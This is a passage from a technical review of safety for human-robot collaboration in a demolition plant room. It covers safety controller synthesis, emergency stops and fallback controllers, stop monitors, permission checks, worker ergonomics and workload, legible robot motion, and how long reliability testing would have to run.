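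A guard in a factory cell could respond to a given danger by slowing the arm, limiting its force, stopping it or switching off a nearby tool. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) developed a method for generating rules to choose between these responses. They applied it to a model of a cell at a British company, where an operator hands workpieces to a robot arm, which holds them at a spot welder.

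Engineers list the hazards, the possible responses and the probability of each event. They also score how much each response disrupts the work and annoys the operator. A program then searches for the rules that best meet a chosen goal. For example, if the operator enters the guarded area, the welder could switch off while the arm carries on under speed and separation monitoring. If the operator comes close to the welding point, the arm stops as well. Work resumes after the operator has left, though in some cases someone must reset the system first.

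The researchers built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard at a time, and compared rules with different goals. For each version, they calculated the probability of returning from a hazardous situation to a safe one without an accident. Rules that put productivity first averaged between 71% and 88% in four versions, and in each of those four at least one hazardous situation was certain to end in an accident. Rules that made the best use of the safety controller averaged at least 98% in all seven.

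This comparison is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. The productivity goal gave no weight to accidents, so the comparison shows what can happen when a designer forgets to include them, but not how much the safer rules would reduce output. The safer rules also benefited from an assumption that the controller reacts faster than the operator moves.

The researchers had no data from the factory, so they calculated the figures from guessed probabilities. They assumed that the operator enters the running cell 10% of the time, that the range finder misses this 5% of the time, and that an accident follows in 20% of cases where nothing intervenes. If each figure applies once per work cycle, 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1% of cycles end in an accident that no rule could prevent, because the controller never detects the operator. The scores of 98% and above exclude such cases because they cover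 only hazards that the controller has sensed.

Generating the rules automatically doesn't guarantee that the final software follows them. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, warn that errors can enter as the design passes between tools and levels of detail, so the code itself needs rigorous testing. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, turned a controller into code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because Covid-19 restrictions kept them away from the physical equipment.

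They argue that frequent cautious shutdowns and simplistic emergency stops limit how well people and robots can work together, which is a good reason to generate finer rules. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, applied the approach to a wheeled robot, again in a manufacturing cell. In the plant room, the method would probably work best for the few hazards that engineers can list in advance, such as a worker entering the robot's path. It can't choose a response to a hazard missing from the model.

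### Why stopping needs a plan

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop for ordinary machinery. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, on the assumption that the machine is safe without power.

An emergency stop that cuts power can make a two-legged robot dangerous. Its motors hold it upright, so it collapses without power and can injure anyone it lands on. A wheeled robot stays upright but can drop its load. A 30-kilogram pipe that falls 1 metre lands on the floor or someone's foot at about 4.4 metres per second. Even a robot that keeps its balance and its load can block people's escape if it stops in the only doorway during a fire.

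These robots need a fallback controller, which takes over with predefined behaviour when the robot must stop or has failed. It is meant to bring the robot to a minimum risk condition, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A self-driving car, for example, may be safer on the roadside than stopped in a fast lane. For the plant-room robot, this might mean the pipe is on the floor, the arm folded, the brakes on and the exit clear.

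Good mechanical design can make a safe stop much easier. If springs close the gripper and apply the brakes when the power fails, the robot keeps holding its pipe without any software. A wheeled base with such brakes is therefore safer for the plant room than a humanoid, unless the work involves stairs or ladders.

Moving to the fallback position can itself be dangerous. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes a humanoid that stops by standing upright with its arms at its sides. Moving into that position may be unsafe if people are close by, the floor is slippery or uneven, or the robot is holding something. Once it is standing, people can attach a support harness and switch it off. The robot needs power until then, so pressing the button doesn't complete an emergency stop in the traditional sense.

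### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked in which situations a humanoid could survive an emergency stop. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, built a monitor called PRISM that estimates this while the robot works. For any state *x*, which includes the robot's position and posture, they define:

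*V(x)* = the probability that a stop beginning in state *x* reaches the minimum risk condition in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit

A state counts as "stoppable" if *V(x)* is at least a chosen threshold, *α*. Which states qualify depends on the robot and on how its fallback controller stops it.

Measuring *V* on a real robot would require trying to stop it thousands of times, and the failures would damage it. The researchers instead recorded a robot doing its normal job and copied moments from the recording into a simulator. They triggered the fallback at each moment and labelled the state safe if the simulated robot reached its standing position, or unsafe if it fell or hit something. They then trained a neural network on these labels. Each label is either safe or unsafe, but if nine in ten similar states end safely, the network's estimate for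 them should settle near 0.9.

PRISM finds the parts of the task where its predictions are worst, takes many more samples there and retrains the network. Testing at regular intervals would waste effort because most moments in a normal job are easy to classify.

A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints that stands a little over 1.2 metres tall, had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. The risk was highest when it picked up or put down the object and lower when it walked. In the typical failure in simulation, the robot's legs stayed still and it did not fall, but its upper body hit something on the way to the stopping posture.

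| Test | Training samples | Safe states identified | Unsafe states identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling with more data | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real G1, PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real G1, even sampling | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |

With about the same amount of data, PRISM missed fewer of the dangerous states. On the real robot, it still missed 5.9% of them and raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. If one moment in ten were unsafe for stopping, the monitor would raise about 9 correct alarms and 27 false ones in every 100 moments, so three in four alarms would be false. A supervisor might soon learn to ignore them. The test on the real robot covered only five runs of the task, so the percentages could easily change with more data.

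The threshold controls this balance. A more cautious threshold protects people better but interrupts the robot's work more often. In a separate simulation test, the monitor identified 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62.1% of safe ones at the most cautious setting. At the least cautious setting, the figures were 81.5% and 98.9%.

The threshold also matters because PRISM is meant to stop the robot before it gets into trouble. If the monitor triggers a stop only once *V* has fallen to 0.5, the stop is as likely to fail as to succeed. At 0.95, the robot still has a good chance of stopping safely. For states in which a stop would probably fail, Sun and colleagues suggest, but have not yet built, a separate recovery behaviour that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely.

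They argue that identifying over 99% of unsafe states achieves the risk reduction required for safety integrity level 2, an industrial reliability grade. This claim is too strong. The 99% came from a simulation of one task, at a setting that also rejected more than a third of the safe states. A reliability grade covers the whole safety function, including its sensors, computers and motors, so a good score for one piece of software isn't enough to establish the grade.

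Changes to the floor reduced detection of unsafe states the most. When the simulated ground had more grip than in training, the share of unsafe states identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet no longer slid slightly as it stopped, so it could tip over instead. Changes to the joints and motors made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues designed PRISM only for a known task in a known environment. In a plant room under demolition, a new pile of pipes could block the space the robot's arms need for a stop, and the monitor would have no training examples of it. PRISM would be more useful for a repeated job at a fixed place, such as loading the waste container. Even there, it currently only warns a human operator, who may have to decide within seconds whether to stop the robot or move it somewhere safer.

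### A stop that works when the planner fails

If the stop command has to pass through the planner, a planner crash can disable the stop. The stop therefore needs its own route to the brakes, with a separate processor or circuit and preferably a separate power supply. If it is meant to work without anyone pressing a button, it also needs its own sensor with a different view of the room.

The wheeled robot's emergency stop can be completely independent because its brakes can engage as soon as a circuit opens. A humanoid's can't be as independent, since its fallback controller needs working software, joint sensors and motors to keep the robot standing. Sun and colleagues trained both their fallback controller and the one that performs the task. Running the fallback controller on a separate computer would protect against a crash in the planner but not against a broken knee motor.

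*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* suggests using several protective systems in parallel, combining physical barriers, hardware and software. It also advises keeping existing physical barriers when autonomy is first introduced. A steel post that prevents the robot from reaching a weakened pipe support will work even if all the robot's computers fail.

### Who may stop the robot, and who may restart it

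Everyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, because the person in danger may be the only one who has noticed it. A red button on the robot isn't enough. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, which presents the views of a maker of stop devices, points out that the button may be out of reach and that people can't always approach a moving robot. Each worker could carry a wireless button large enough to press in thick gloves, and the supervisor could have another outside.

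A wireless emergency stop button has a radio link that can also fail. If the robot carries on after losing contact with the button, the worker may not find out that the button is dead until they need it. If the robot stops whenever it loses contact, a dead battery will halt the work but can't leave the worker unprotected.

On a humanoid, an emergency stop button that cuts the power can make the robot fall onto the person pressing it, so the ordinary button should start the fallback instead. Technicians may still need a way to cut the power when the fallback has gone wrong. This control should be placed where nobody will press it by mistake in an emergency.

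Far fewer people should be able to restart the robot. The same Automation World article warns that somebody may be working in a blind spot when a machine restarts remotely, and describes a system that requires a manual reset first. This is a sensible precaution in a factory, but in the plant room it can expose a worker to more radiation. If walking to the robot and resetting it takes two extra minutes at 0.5 millisieverts an hour, the worker receives about 0.017 millisieverts more.

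The small dose a worker receives while resetting the robot on site is worth accepting after a stop caused by a person in the robot's path. If false alarms stop the robot every ten minutes, however, the doses add up and the workers may start looking for ways to avoid the reset. A reasonable compromise is to allow a remote restart only if the supervisor can see all round the robot with separate cameras and both workers confirm by radio that they are clear.

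### Losing the link or the permission

A robot can check its radio link by listening for a short message that the supervisor's console sends several times a second. The designer has to choose how many messages the robot can miss before it reacts. At 1 metre per second, a robot that waits two seconds travels 2 metres before it reacts. Waiting only 0.2 seconds cuts this to 20 centimetres, but the robot will then stop repeatedly if the link often drops out for half a second.

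The robot should usually slow down before it stops. The plant-room robot could drop to 0.2 metres per second as soon as the messages are late and start its fallback five seconds later, after travelling about 1 metre. This delay is acceptable only because the robot can still detect workers and brake for them without the link.

The RAIN white paper advises keeping remote control as a backup in case the autonomous software fails. It adds that the remote-control link then becomes part of the system, so engineers have to show that it is adequately safe too. Relying on a supervisor to rescue the robot is of little use if thick concrete blocks the signal where the robot is likely to get stuck.

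Losing permission is a different problem from a fault or hazard. Suppose the supervisor learns that another crew is about to open the waste container and cancels the delivery. Nothing has broken and nobody is in the robot's path, so a guard that checks only distances and speeds would let the robot continue. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes this distinction and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. The robot therefore needs a separate check that it still has permission for each action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on such checks under the name "runtime action authorization".

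Gill-Lakhowal also points out that physical actions can't always stop halfway without creating new risks. Factories may already have approved ways to leave each stage of a process, but engineers should check that these cover what the robot now does. The plant-room robot could use exits like these when it loses permission to deliver a pipe:

| What the robot is doing | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Reaching for a pipe | Withdraw the empty gripper and stay put |
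| Lifting it | Lower it to the same spot if the spot is still clear |
| Crossing open floor | Stop, lower the pipe and fold the arm |
| Passing through the doorway | Continue slowly to the nearer clear side, then stop |

If a fault caused the stop, these exits may not be available, because the faulty part might be the arm that has to lower the pipe. The robot then has to rely on its brakes and spring-closed gripper.

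Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests can miss short but dangerous moments. If one such moment takes up 2% of each trip, 100 random tests have a 13% chance of missing it. Engineers should add tests at the moments they suspect are dangerous, such as when the pipe leaves the floor or the robot's wheels cross the threshold. They should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

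### May the robot delay a stop?

If somebody presses the emergency stop while the robot is halfway through the exit, stopping at once may trap both workers inside. The robot needs to move another 1.2 metres to clear the doorway, which takes four seconds at 0.3 metres per second.

The argument for a delay is that stopping immediately can leave everyone in more danger. A robot that stops in an exit could be fatal if the room is on fire, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step will fall. Every fallback controller already allows some delay for this reason, since lowering a pipe or regaining balance takes time. It would be inconsistent to accept those movements but never allow a few seconds of driving.

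The argument against delaying the stop is that the person who pressed the button may have seen a danger the robot hasn't detected. A worker's sleeve may have caught on the pipe, or the wheels may be crushing a foot that the scanner can't see. Four more seconds of driving could then cause a severe injury. If the planner decides whether to delay, the stop also depends on the software that may have caused the emergency. Workers also need to be able to predict what the button will do, especially when they have no time to think.

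The objection is stronger when a worker beside the robot presses the button. A few extra minutes of radiation exposure behind a blocked exit are much less serious than a crushed foot. The wheeled robot should therefore stop its wheels and arm at once, keep hold of its load and wait for someone to move it. Workers also need a way to move it by hand, such as a lever that releases the brakes, in case a fire starts or the power fails.

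Delaying the stop is easier to justify when the robot has lost its link or its permission and no one has reported immediate danger. The robot can then clear the doorway before stopping, as long as the fallback controller, not the planner, carries out the move. Engineers should set the maximum distance and time in advance and test the move with a full load. The guard should stay active throughout, and the move should end immediately if the robot touches anything unexpected or somebody presses a button.

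## Physical and mental load on the people beside the robot

A robot can obey every speed limit and stop on command, yet still wear out the people who work beside it. A worker who bends down for each pipe may go home uninjured every day yet have a bad back within a few years. Another may finish each shift exhausted from watching where the robot is going. Ergonomics is the practice of fitting work to people's bodies and minds. A robot that makes decisions can help, for example by holding a part at the right height for each worker, but its decisions also make its movements harder to anticipate.

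### Scoring posture and workload

Research on working beside robots often uses the Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA), which Lynn McAtamney and Nigel Corlett published in 1993. It scores a posture from 1 to 7. An assessor rates the positions of the arm and wrist, then those of the neck, trunk and legs, and combines the ratings using tables. For example, an upper arm within 20 degrees of hanging straight down gets 1 point, and one raised between 45 and 90 degrees gets 3. Heavy loads and repetition add points. A posture with a final score of 1 or 2 is acceptable, while one that scores 7 needs to be changed immediately.

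The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance.

The two measures can diverge. A plant-room worker who stands upright while keeping track of a saw, a radio and a moving robot may have a good RULA score but a high NASA-TLX score. Kneeling with a raised saw on a quiet day may produce a poor RULA score even though the NASA-TLX score is low.

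### Bringing the work to the worker

The simplest way for a robot to reduce strain is to carry some of the weight. Suppose a worker and a robot carry a uniform 2-metre pipe that weighs 20 kilograms. If each holds one end, each carries 10 kilograms. If the robot instead grips the pipe 1.25 metres from the worker's end, the robot carries 16 kilograms and the worker carries 4.

A robot can also hold a part where the worker can reach it comfortably. Teeravarunyou, Vongbunyong and colleagues (2026), in *A vision-based closed-loop framework for adaptive ergonomic human-robot collaboration*, tested a robot arm that holds a mock battery while a person works on its screws. The method repeats four steps:

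1. A camera locates the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist.
2. Software calculates the angle of the elbow and compares it with a target of 90 to 100 degrees.
3. If the arm is too straight, the robot raises the battery. If it is too bent, the robot lowers it. The angle of the upper arm controls the battery's distance from the person in a similar way.
4. The camera measures the new posture, and the robot corrects again if necessary.

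The robot moves faster the further the worker's joint angles are outside their target ranges, up to 6 centimetres per second at 15 degrees or more. At an elbow angle of 110 degrees, 10 degrees too straight, it raises the battery at 6 × 10/15 = 4 centimetres per second. It stays still when the angles are within range, so it doesn't react to every small movement.

Thirty industrial workers did the task with the robot adjusting the battery and with the battery in a fixed position.

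| Screws | RULA, fixed | RULA, adjusted | Time, fixed | Time, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, 26 cm away | 5.68 | 4.47 | 50.2 s | 69.5 s |
| Far, 52 cm away | 6.16 | 4.59 | 43.9 s | 57.8 s |

Posture improved most for the far screws, and participants' physical comfort ratings rose from 3.45 to 4.41 out of 5. But the adjusted posture scores were still well above 2. The work also took about a third longer, partly because the times included the robot's first move into position. If a plant-room worker did 40 such tasks in a shift, an extra 19.3 seconds on each would add about 0.1 millisieverts to their radiation dose.

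The comparison probably favours the robot. Participants had to keep their feet in one place, so they couldn't step closer to the far screws as they might in ordinary work. The robot also tilted the battery towards them, while the fixed battery lay flat. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the tilt, which a tilted stand would also provide.

Teeravarunyou and colleagues also conclude that the robot made posture depend less on a person's height, but the evidence is weak. Each extra 10 centimetres of height raised the RULA score by about 0.23 points at the fixed station and 0.20 at the adjusted one. Only the effect at the fixed station was statistically significant, but the two effects are nearly the same size.

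Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization*, applied a similar idea to carrying. Their software looks for the arm posture that minimises

*αs² + βm² + γ Σ(q − q₀)²*

Here *s* is a posture score for the arm in the worse position. The second term, *m*, measures the difference between the arms' ability to push in the direction of the load and a reference value. The last term penalises large changes from the person's starting joint angles, *q₀*. The designer chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The software then works out where the object would be if the person adopted that posture, and the robot moves its end of the object to match, which guides the person's hands into place.

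*Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) explains that the RULA posture score and a related whole-body score, REBA, are hard to optimise directly because they change in steps. An upper arm gets 3 points whether it is raised 50 or 85 degrees, so lowering it from 85 to 50 would help but leave the score unchanged. To make REBA easier to optimise, Li and colleagues replaced its steps with sloping lines.

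They report significant improvements in measured muscle activity. In some tests, however, two people carried the object and one copied the recommended posture. Those tests can show that the posture is easier on the muscles, but not that a robot can guide somebody into it. In the plant room, the robot would also have to avoid shifting the pipe they were carrying together while the worker stepped over a hose.

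### Who chooses the layout and the pace

A robot that optimises a worker's posture also takes a decision away from the worker. In *Influence of task decision autonomy on physical ergonomics and robot performances*, Pantano, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested letting people arrange the work themselves instead. Participants worked with a robot arm to build stacks of parts and insulating layers for a furnace. In one condition, they chose where to place the parts that the robot would pick up, but not which jobs it did. In the other, the researchers fixed the positions in advance. The analysis covered 16 people who tried both conditions.

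Participants felt significantly more autonomous when they chose the positions. Their posture did not change significantly, with average RULA scores between about 5.6 and 5.9 in both conditions. Completion time did not change significantly either, at roughly two minutes.

One reason may be that nobody had told the participants what to aim for. Some put the parts within easy reach, while one person put them near the robot to save time and accepted a worse posture. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on posture. The results suggest that employers can let people choose where to put the parts without losing much time, but that people need some guidance on how to arrange them comfortably.

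van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, gave people control over the order and timing of the work instead. Twenty participants each filled boards with coloured tiles alongside a two-armed robot. The person filled one row of six slots, the robot filled the other, and tiles opposite each other had to match. Before placing a tile, the person had to count small marks on its back. Everyone did ten boards in each of three conditions.

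| Who led | How it worked | Time per tile | Workload compared with the fast robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The person chose the order, and the robot matched each tile | 6.8 s | Lower on all five scales |
| The robot, fast | The robot chose the order and worked one tile ahead | 7.5 s | – |
| The robot, slow | The robot chose the order and waited for the person after each tile | 8.5 s | Lower mental demand and time pressure |

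The five scales are all the NASA-TLX scales except performance, which hardly changed. The robot's arms moved at the same speed in every condition, so the slow robot differed only in when it started each movement.

Output could not vary much, because every board had a fixed 90-second slot and people who finished early had to wait. Without the fixed slots, the slow robot would have lowered output, since people placed about 12% fewer tiles per minute with it than with the fast one. Letting the person lead reduced workload and time per tile.

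It is less clear that autonomy itself made the difference. When the robot led, people had to watch which tile it picked and where it placed the tile, but they could ignore the robot when they led. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that this extra watching may have raised the workload. Participants also rated physical demand lower when they led, although the physical work was the same, so the ratings may partly reflect a general preference for leading. The results for mental demand and time pressure are the strongest. The others would not remain statistically significant after correction for five comparisons.

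Giving workers more control over a robot doesn't always improve their work. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (2025), 40 students assembled keyboards by hand and then with a robot. Depending on their workstation, they could pause the robot, change its speed, choose its tasks or edit its program. Most of those who could change the speed and tasks did so, and they often became more productive and found the work more motivating. However, production was frequently less reliable, and psychological risks to safety increased. Because the students worked by hand first, practice may explain some of the gain in productivity.

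In the plant room, the workers could decide when the robot approaches, for example by pressing a button when a pipe is ready, while the robot still chooses its route. If this added 10 seconds to each of 40 pipes, each worker would receive about 0.06 millisieverts more per shift. The extra dose matters, but a worker who summons the robot doesn't have to keep looking up from the saw to see whether it is coming.

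### Adaptive but predictable

A robot that keeps adapting can be efficient and still be tiring to work beside. Suppose the plant-room robot compares two routes every second and always takes the faster one. If their travel times differ by only half a second, small measurement errors could make it turn back and forth, and the workers would have to watch it constantly.

Researchers distinguish two qualities that make a robot's movement easy to understand. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what people expect from a robot whose goal they already know. It is *legible* if people who don't know the goal can work it out quickly by watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes predictable motion as maximising *P*(motion | goal) and legible motion as maximising *P*(goal | motion).

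A movement that people expect from a robot can leave them less sure of its direction than a less expected one. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pass a worker on the left or the right. People would expect it to drift slightly left 40% of the time if it were going left and 30% of the time if it were going right. After seeing the drift, the worker can be only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, sure that the robot is going left. A wide swing to the left might have a probability of only 5% if the robot were going left, but 0.1% if it were going right. People would expect the swing much less than the drift, but seeing it would make the worker 98% sure that the robot is going left.

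*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that even when a robot's goal is clear, sudden replanning, jitter or an odd recovery can still surprise people. It recommends that the robot's normal movements be smooth and repeatable, and that people be able to recognise when it is replanning.

Goyal and colleagues tested which intentions a robot should signal. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a 2-metre-wide laboratory hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second. The researchers compared five control programs by measuring how long before their closest point the person and robot had settled on paths that left a comfortable gap, and how much of the avoiding the robot did.

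| What the robot signalled | Gap settled before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| A passing side, updated to suit the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A passing side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

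Signalling the destination was useless because people could already see that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway. They needed to know which side it would take. Even a side chosen at random helped them settle earlier, but they rated the robot more competent when it responded to their movements. A robot that adapts to people therefore need not confuse them if it adapts early and gives them a clear signal.

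The evidence is limited because the researchers added the timing measure after the experiment, and participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly. The two adaptive programs also made way for people more, so participants may have rated them higher for this as much as for clarity.

In a second study, another 45 people walked while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They settled on a gap 2.35 seconds before the closest point with the best program and 0.81 seconds before with no signal. Their ratings of the programs no longer differed significantly. Signals in a robot's movement can apparently help people who are paying little attention to it, but these people could still see the robot and step aside. In the earlier plant-room example, the kneeling worker needed four seconds to free the saw and stand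 up, so even the best signal would have come too late.

Faster robot movement also surprises people. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people moved objects at a table opposite a robot arm in virtual reality. When the arm's speed rose from 60 to 180 degrees per second, average surprise rose from 1.19 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 6, and fear from 1.18 to 1.67. The NASA-TLX workload score rose from 38.2 to 47.5, but people took no longer to finish.

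These levels of fear were low, and they fell with practice. But a real arm carrying a steel pipe might cause much more fear, because it can hurt someone and a virtual arm can't. Some workers in the experiment by Teeravarunyou and colleagues were uneasy when the robot came closer or moved unexpectedly, even though its average safety rating was no worse than the fixed station's.

Robots can limit surprises by adapting between rounds of work instead of during them. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a robot that learns how a particular person moves and how long they take, then adjusts its schedule and movements for later rounds. The adaptation improved teamwork in a user study. This approach suits repeated tasks better than demolition, where the next pipe may be a different length and in a different place.

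Other methods adapt from moment to moment. The robot in Manzardo (2026) adjusts its speed to how closely a person is watching it and its path to that person's mental load. Slowing down near someone who is looking away makes sense, but workers may find it harder to predict a robot whose speed depends on where they look. In the plant room, a hood could also hide their eyes from the camera.

A simpler remedy is to program the robot to change its plan less readily. For example, it could change routes only when that saves at least five seconds, and pause briefly before turning. These limits should not apply when the robot stops or slows to protect someone.

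### Work intensity, surveillance and working alone

Ergonomics also covers psychosocial risks, which are risks of harm from how employers organise and supervise work. In an article about collaborative robots (cobots), EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, reports that cobot use was associated with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more working alone in its own survey of workers.

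An association does not show that the robots caused these conditions. Employers who already push for high output and monitor their staff closely may be more likely to buy robots. Cobots may also be more common in jobs that people already did alone. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after a robot arrives and compare them with similar workers who don't get one.

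A robot could nevertheless plausibly cause each problem. It can intensify work by taking over the easy parts. Suppose the two plant-room workers used to alternate between cutting pipes and carrying them. If the robot does all the carrying, they may spend the whole shift cutting, with less weight to lift but more time in the same posture and more vibration from the saw.

Systems that protect workers can also be used for surveillance. A system that keeps the robot away from people has to record where they are, and one that improves their posture has to film them. An employer could use the same data to count breaks or compare workers' speeds. Deleting the data as soon as the robot has used it would prevent this, but investigators may need some of it after an accident.

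Working alone is particularly dangerous in the plant room. If a second robot later replaces one of the two workers, the other will have nobody nearby to press the emergency stop or help them out.

EU-OSHA also lists stress from complex or unreliable technology, and problems from trusting it too little or too much. False alarms can make workers anxious and distract them, and over-trust makes them less watchful, as it does with remote supervisors. The agency recommends consulting workers early, including about changes to their tasks.

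Workers may also like a robot that makes their work harder. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Billing, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of older workers who did a second task while assembling parts with a robot. The workers were positive about the technology, but they made more errors and took longer as the mental demand rose. An employer who only asks workers whether they like the robot could miss these problems.

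### Protective suits, noise and heat

The experiments on posture, pace and legible movement took place under controlled conditions, and one used virtual reality. Many of the participants were students or other young adults, although the 30 people who worked on the battery screws did manual work in industry. *Understanding Cognitive Impacts of Robots in Worker Robot Collaboration in Modular Construction* (2025) is about construction workers, but it also relies on a controlled experiment. EU-OSHA's survey data come from real workplaces, but they can't show how a particular robot affects the crew working with it.

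None of the experiments on posture, pace or legible movement were designed to test the effects of dust, heat or protective suits. It is therefore unclear how large the benefits would be in a plant room, and some of the methods may not work there without changes.

A bulky suit limits how far a worker can reach and bend. An elbow angle of 90 to 100 degrees may be comfortable in a shirt but tiring in stiff fabric. Loose sleeves also make it harder for a camera to find the elbow. Even without suits, the camera in the battery experiment misjudged the angle by 6.3 degrees on average, which is more than half the width of the target range.

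Thick gloves make it harder for a worker to feel whether the robot has taken the weight of a pipe. If the worker lets go too early, the pipe falls. The robot therefore needs to confirm a handover with a signal the worker can easily see or feel, such as a firm tug on the pipe.

Noise, dust and hoods can keep workers from hearing or seeing a robot, or from noticing a headset warning. A robot that swings wide to signal which side it will pass on gives no warning to someone who is facing away or can't see it through the dust.

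Heat and fatigue slow people down during a shift, but the robot keeps the same pace, so a pace that suits a worker at eight in the morning may be too fast by noon. This is another reason to let workers summon the robot, because the pace then falls as they tire. They also react more slowly, so they need earlier warnings.

A mock-up could settle many of these questions without exposing anyone to radiation. A crew in full suits could do the same work with and without the robot, with the saws running, for a full shift. Researchers could record posture, NASA-TLX workload ratings, errors and how often people look up at the robot. They should compare the last hour with the first to detect fatigue, which a short trial would miss.

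Reducing strain can also increase exposure to other dangers. Suppose heat and tiredness currently force the workers to leave the plant room after 45 minutes. If the robot does the carrying, they may be able to stay for an hour, and their employer may expect them to. Each worker would receive an extra 0.125 millisieverts of radiation per visit. The employer should therefore base the length of visits on the radiation dose as well as on how tired the workers feel.

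## Showing that the robot is safe enough, and what the law requires

Before an employer sends the robot into the plant room with two workers, somebody has to show that its limits, guards and stops work well enough together. The evidence has to include analysis as well as a count of dangerous failures over a long period of running. Testing alone would take far longer than anyone can wait to confirm the low failure rates that safety engineers aim for.

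### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The probability that it runs for *N* hours without a dangerous failure is *e*^(−*λN*). If testers see no dangerous failures in *N* hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting *e*^(−*λN*) to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*N* dangerous failures an hour.

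| Clean hours | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 80 (a two-week trial) | One in 27 hours |
| 2,000 (a year of single shifts) | One in 670 hours |
| 100,000 | One in 33,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million hours |

The safety functions of the robot's arm generally need performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 340 years for one robot running day and night, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 100. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

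Engineers can usually calculate such a rate for a brake circuit from the known failure rates of its parts. They can't do this for a planner, because software fails in situations its designers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out like a relay, and there is no table of how often those situations occur.

The clean hours also count only for the software and conditions tested. If engineers retrain the pipe classifier or the crew moves to another room, the count starts again from zero. In demolition, this can happen several times a shift because the site keeps changing. Some results, such as those for the brakes, may carry over, but the engineers then need an argument for why the change doesn't affect them.

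Testing the planner and the guard separately makes the tests much more useful. Suppose the planner runs for 3,000 hours in an empty mock-up without choosing a dangerous movement, so it probably chooses one less than once in 1,000 hours. Engineers then stage 3,000 dangerous movements towards a dummy, and the guard stops every one, so it probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the robot would injure somebody less than once in a million hours. Staging the 3,000 movements would take about 250 hours at one every five minutes.

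The weak point is the assumption that the planner and the guard fail independently. If 1% of the planner's dangerous choices happen in dust too thick for the guard's scanner to detect anyone, the combined rate is about one in 91,000 hours, eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. Tests in a mock-up with clean air would not reveal this.

### Searching for hazards before testing

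A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Hazard analysis is the search for situations in which a machine could hurt people, and engineers still do much of it with checklists and experience. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) automated part of this search in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*.

In their first example, a worker fetches a part, puts it in front of a robot and starts the robot from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes close, but the worker can override the scanner with a button. The researchers planted this override and a delay before the robot stops as flaws for their method to find.

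Huck and colleagues described the worker and the robot as a set of states and events, such as walking to the table or pressing a button. A program then worked through the possible sequences of events. Engineers normally use this kind of program to design controllers that avoid bad outcomes, but Huck's team reversed the goal and kept every sequence that could end with the worker beside a running robot.

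The program found 22 unsafe sequences of human actions within a limit of ten events. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and reaches in to place it while the robot is running.

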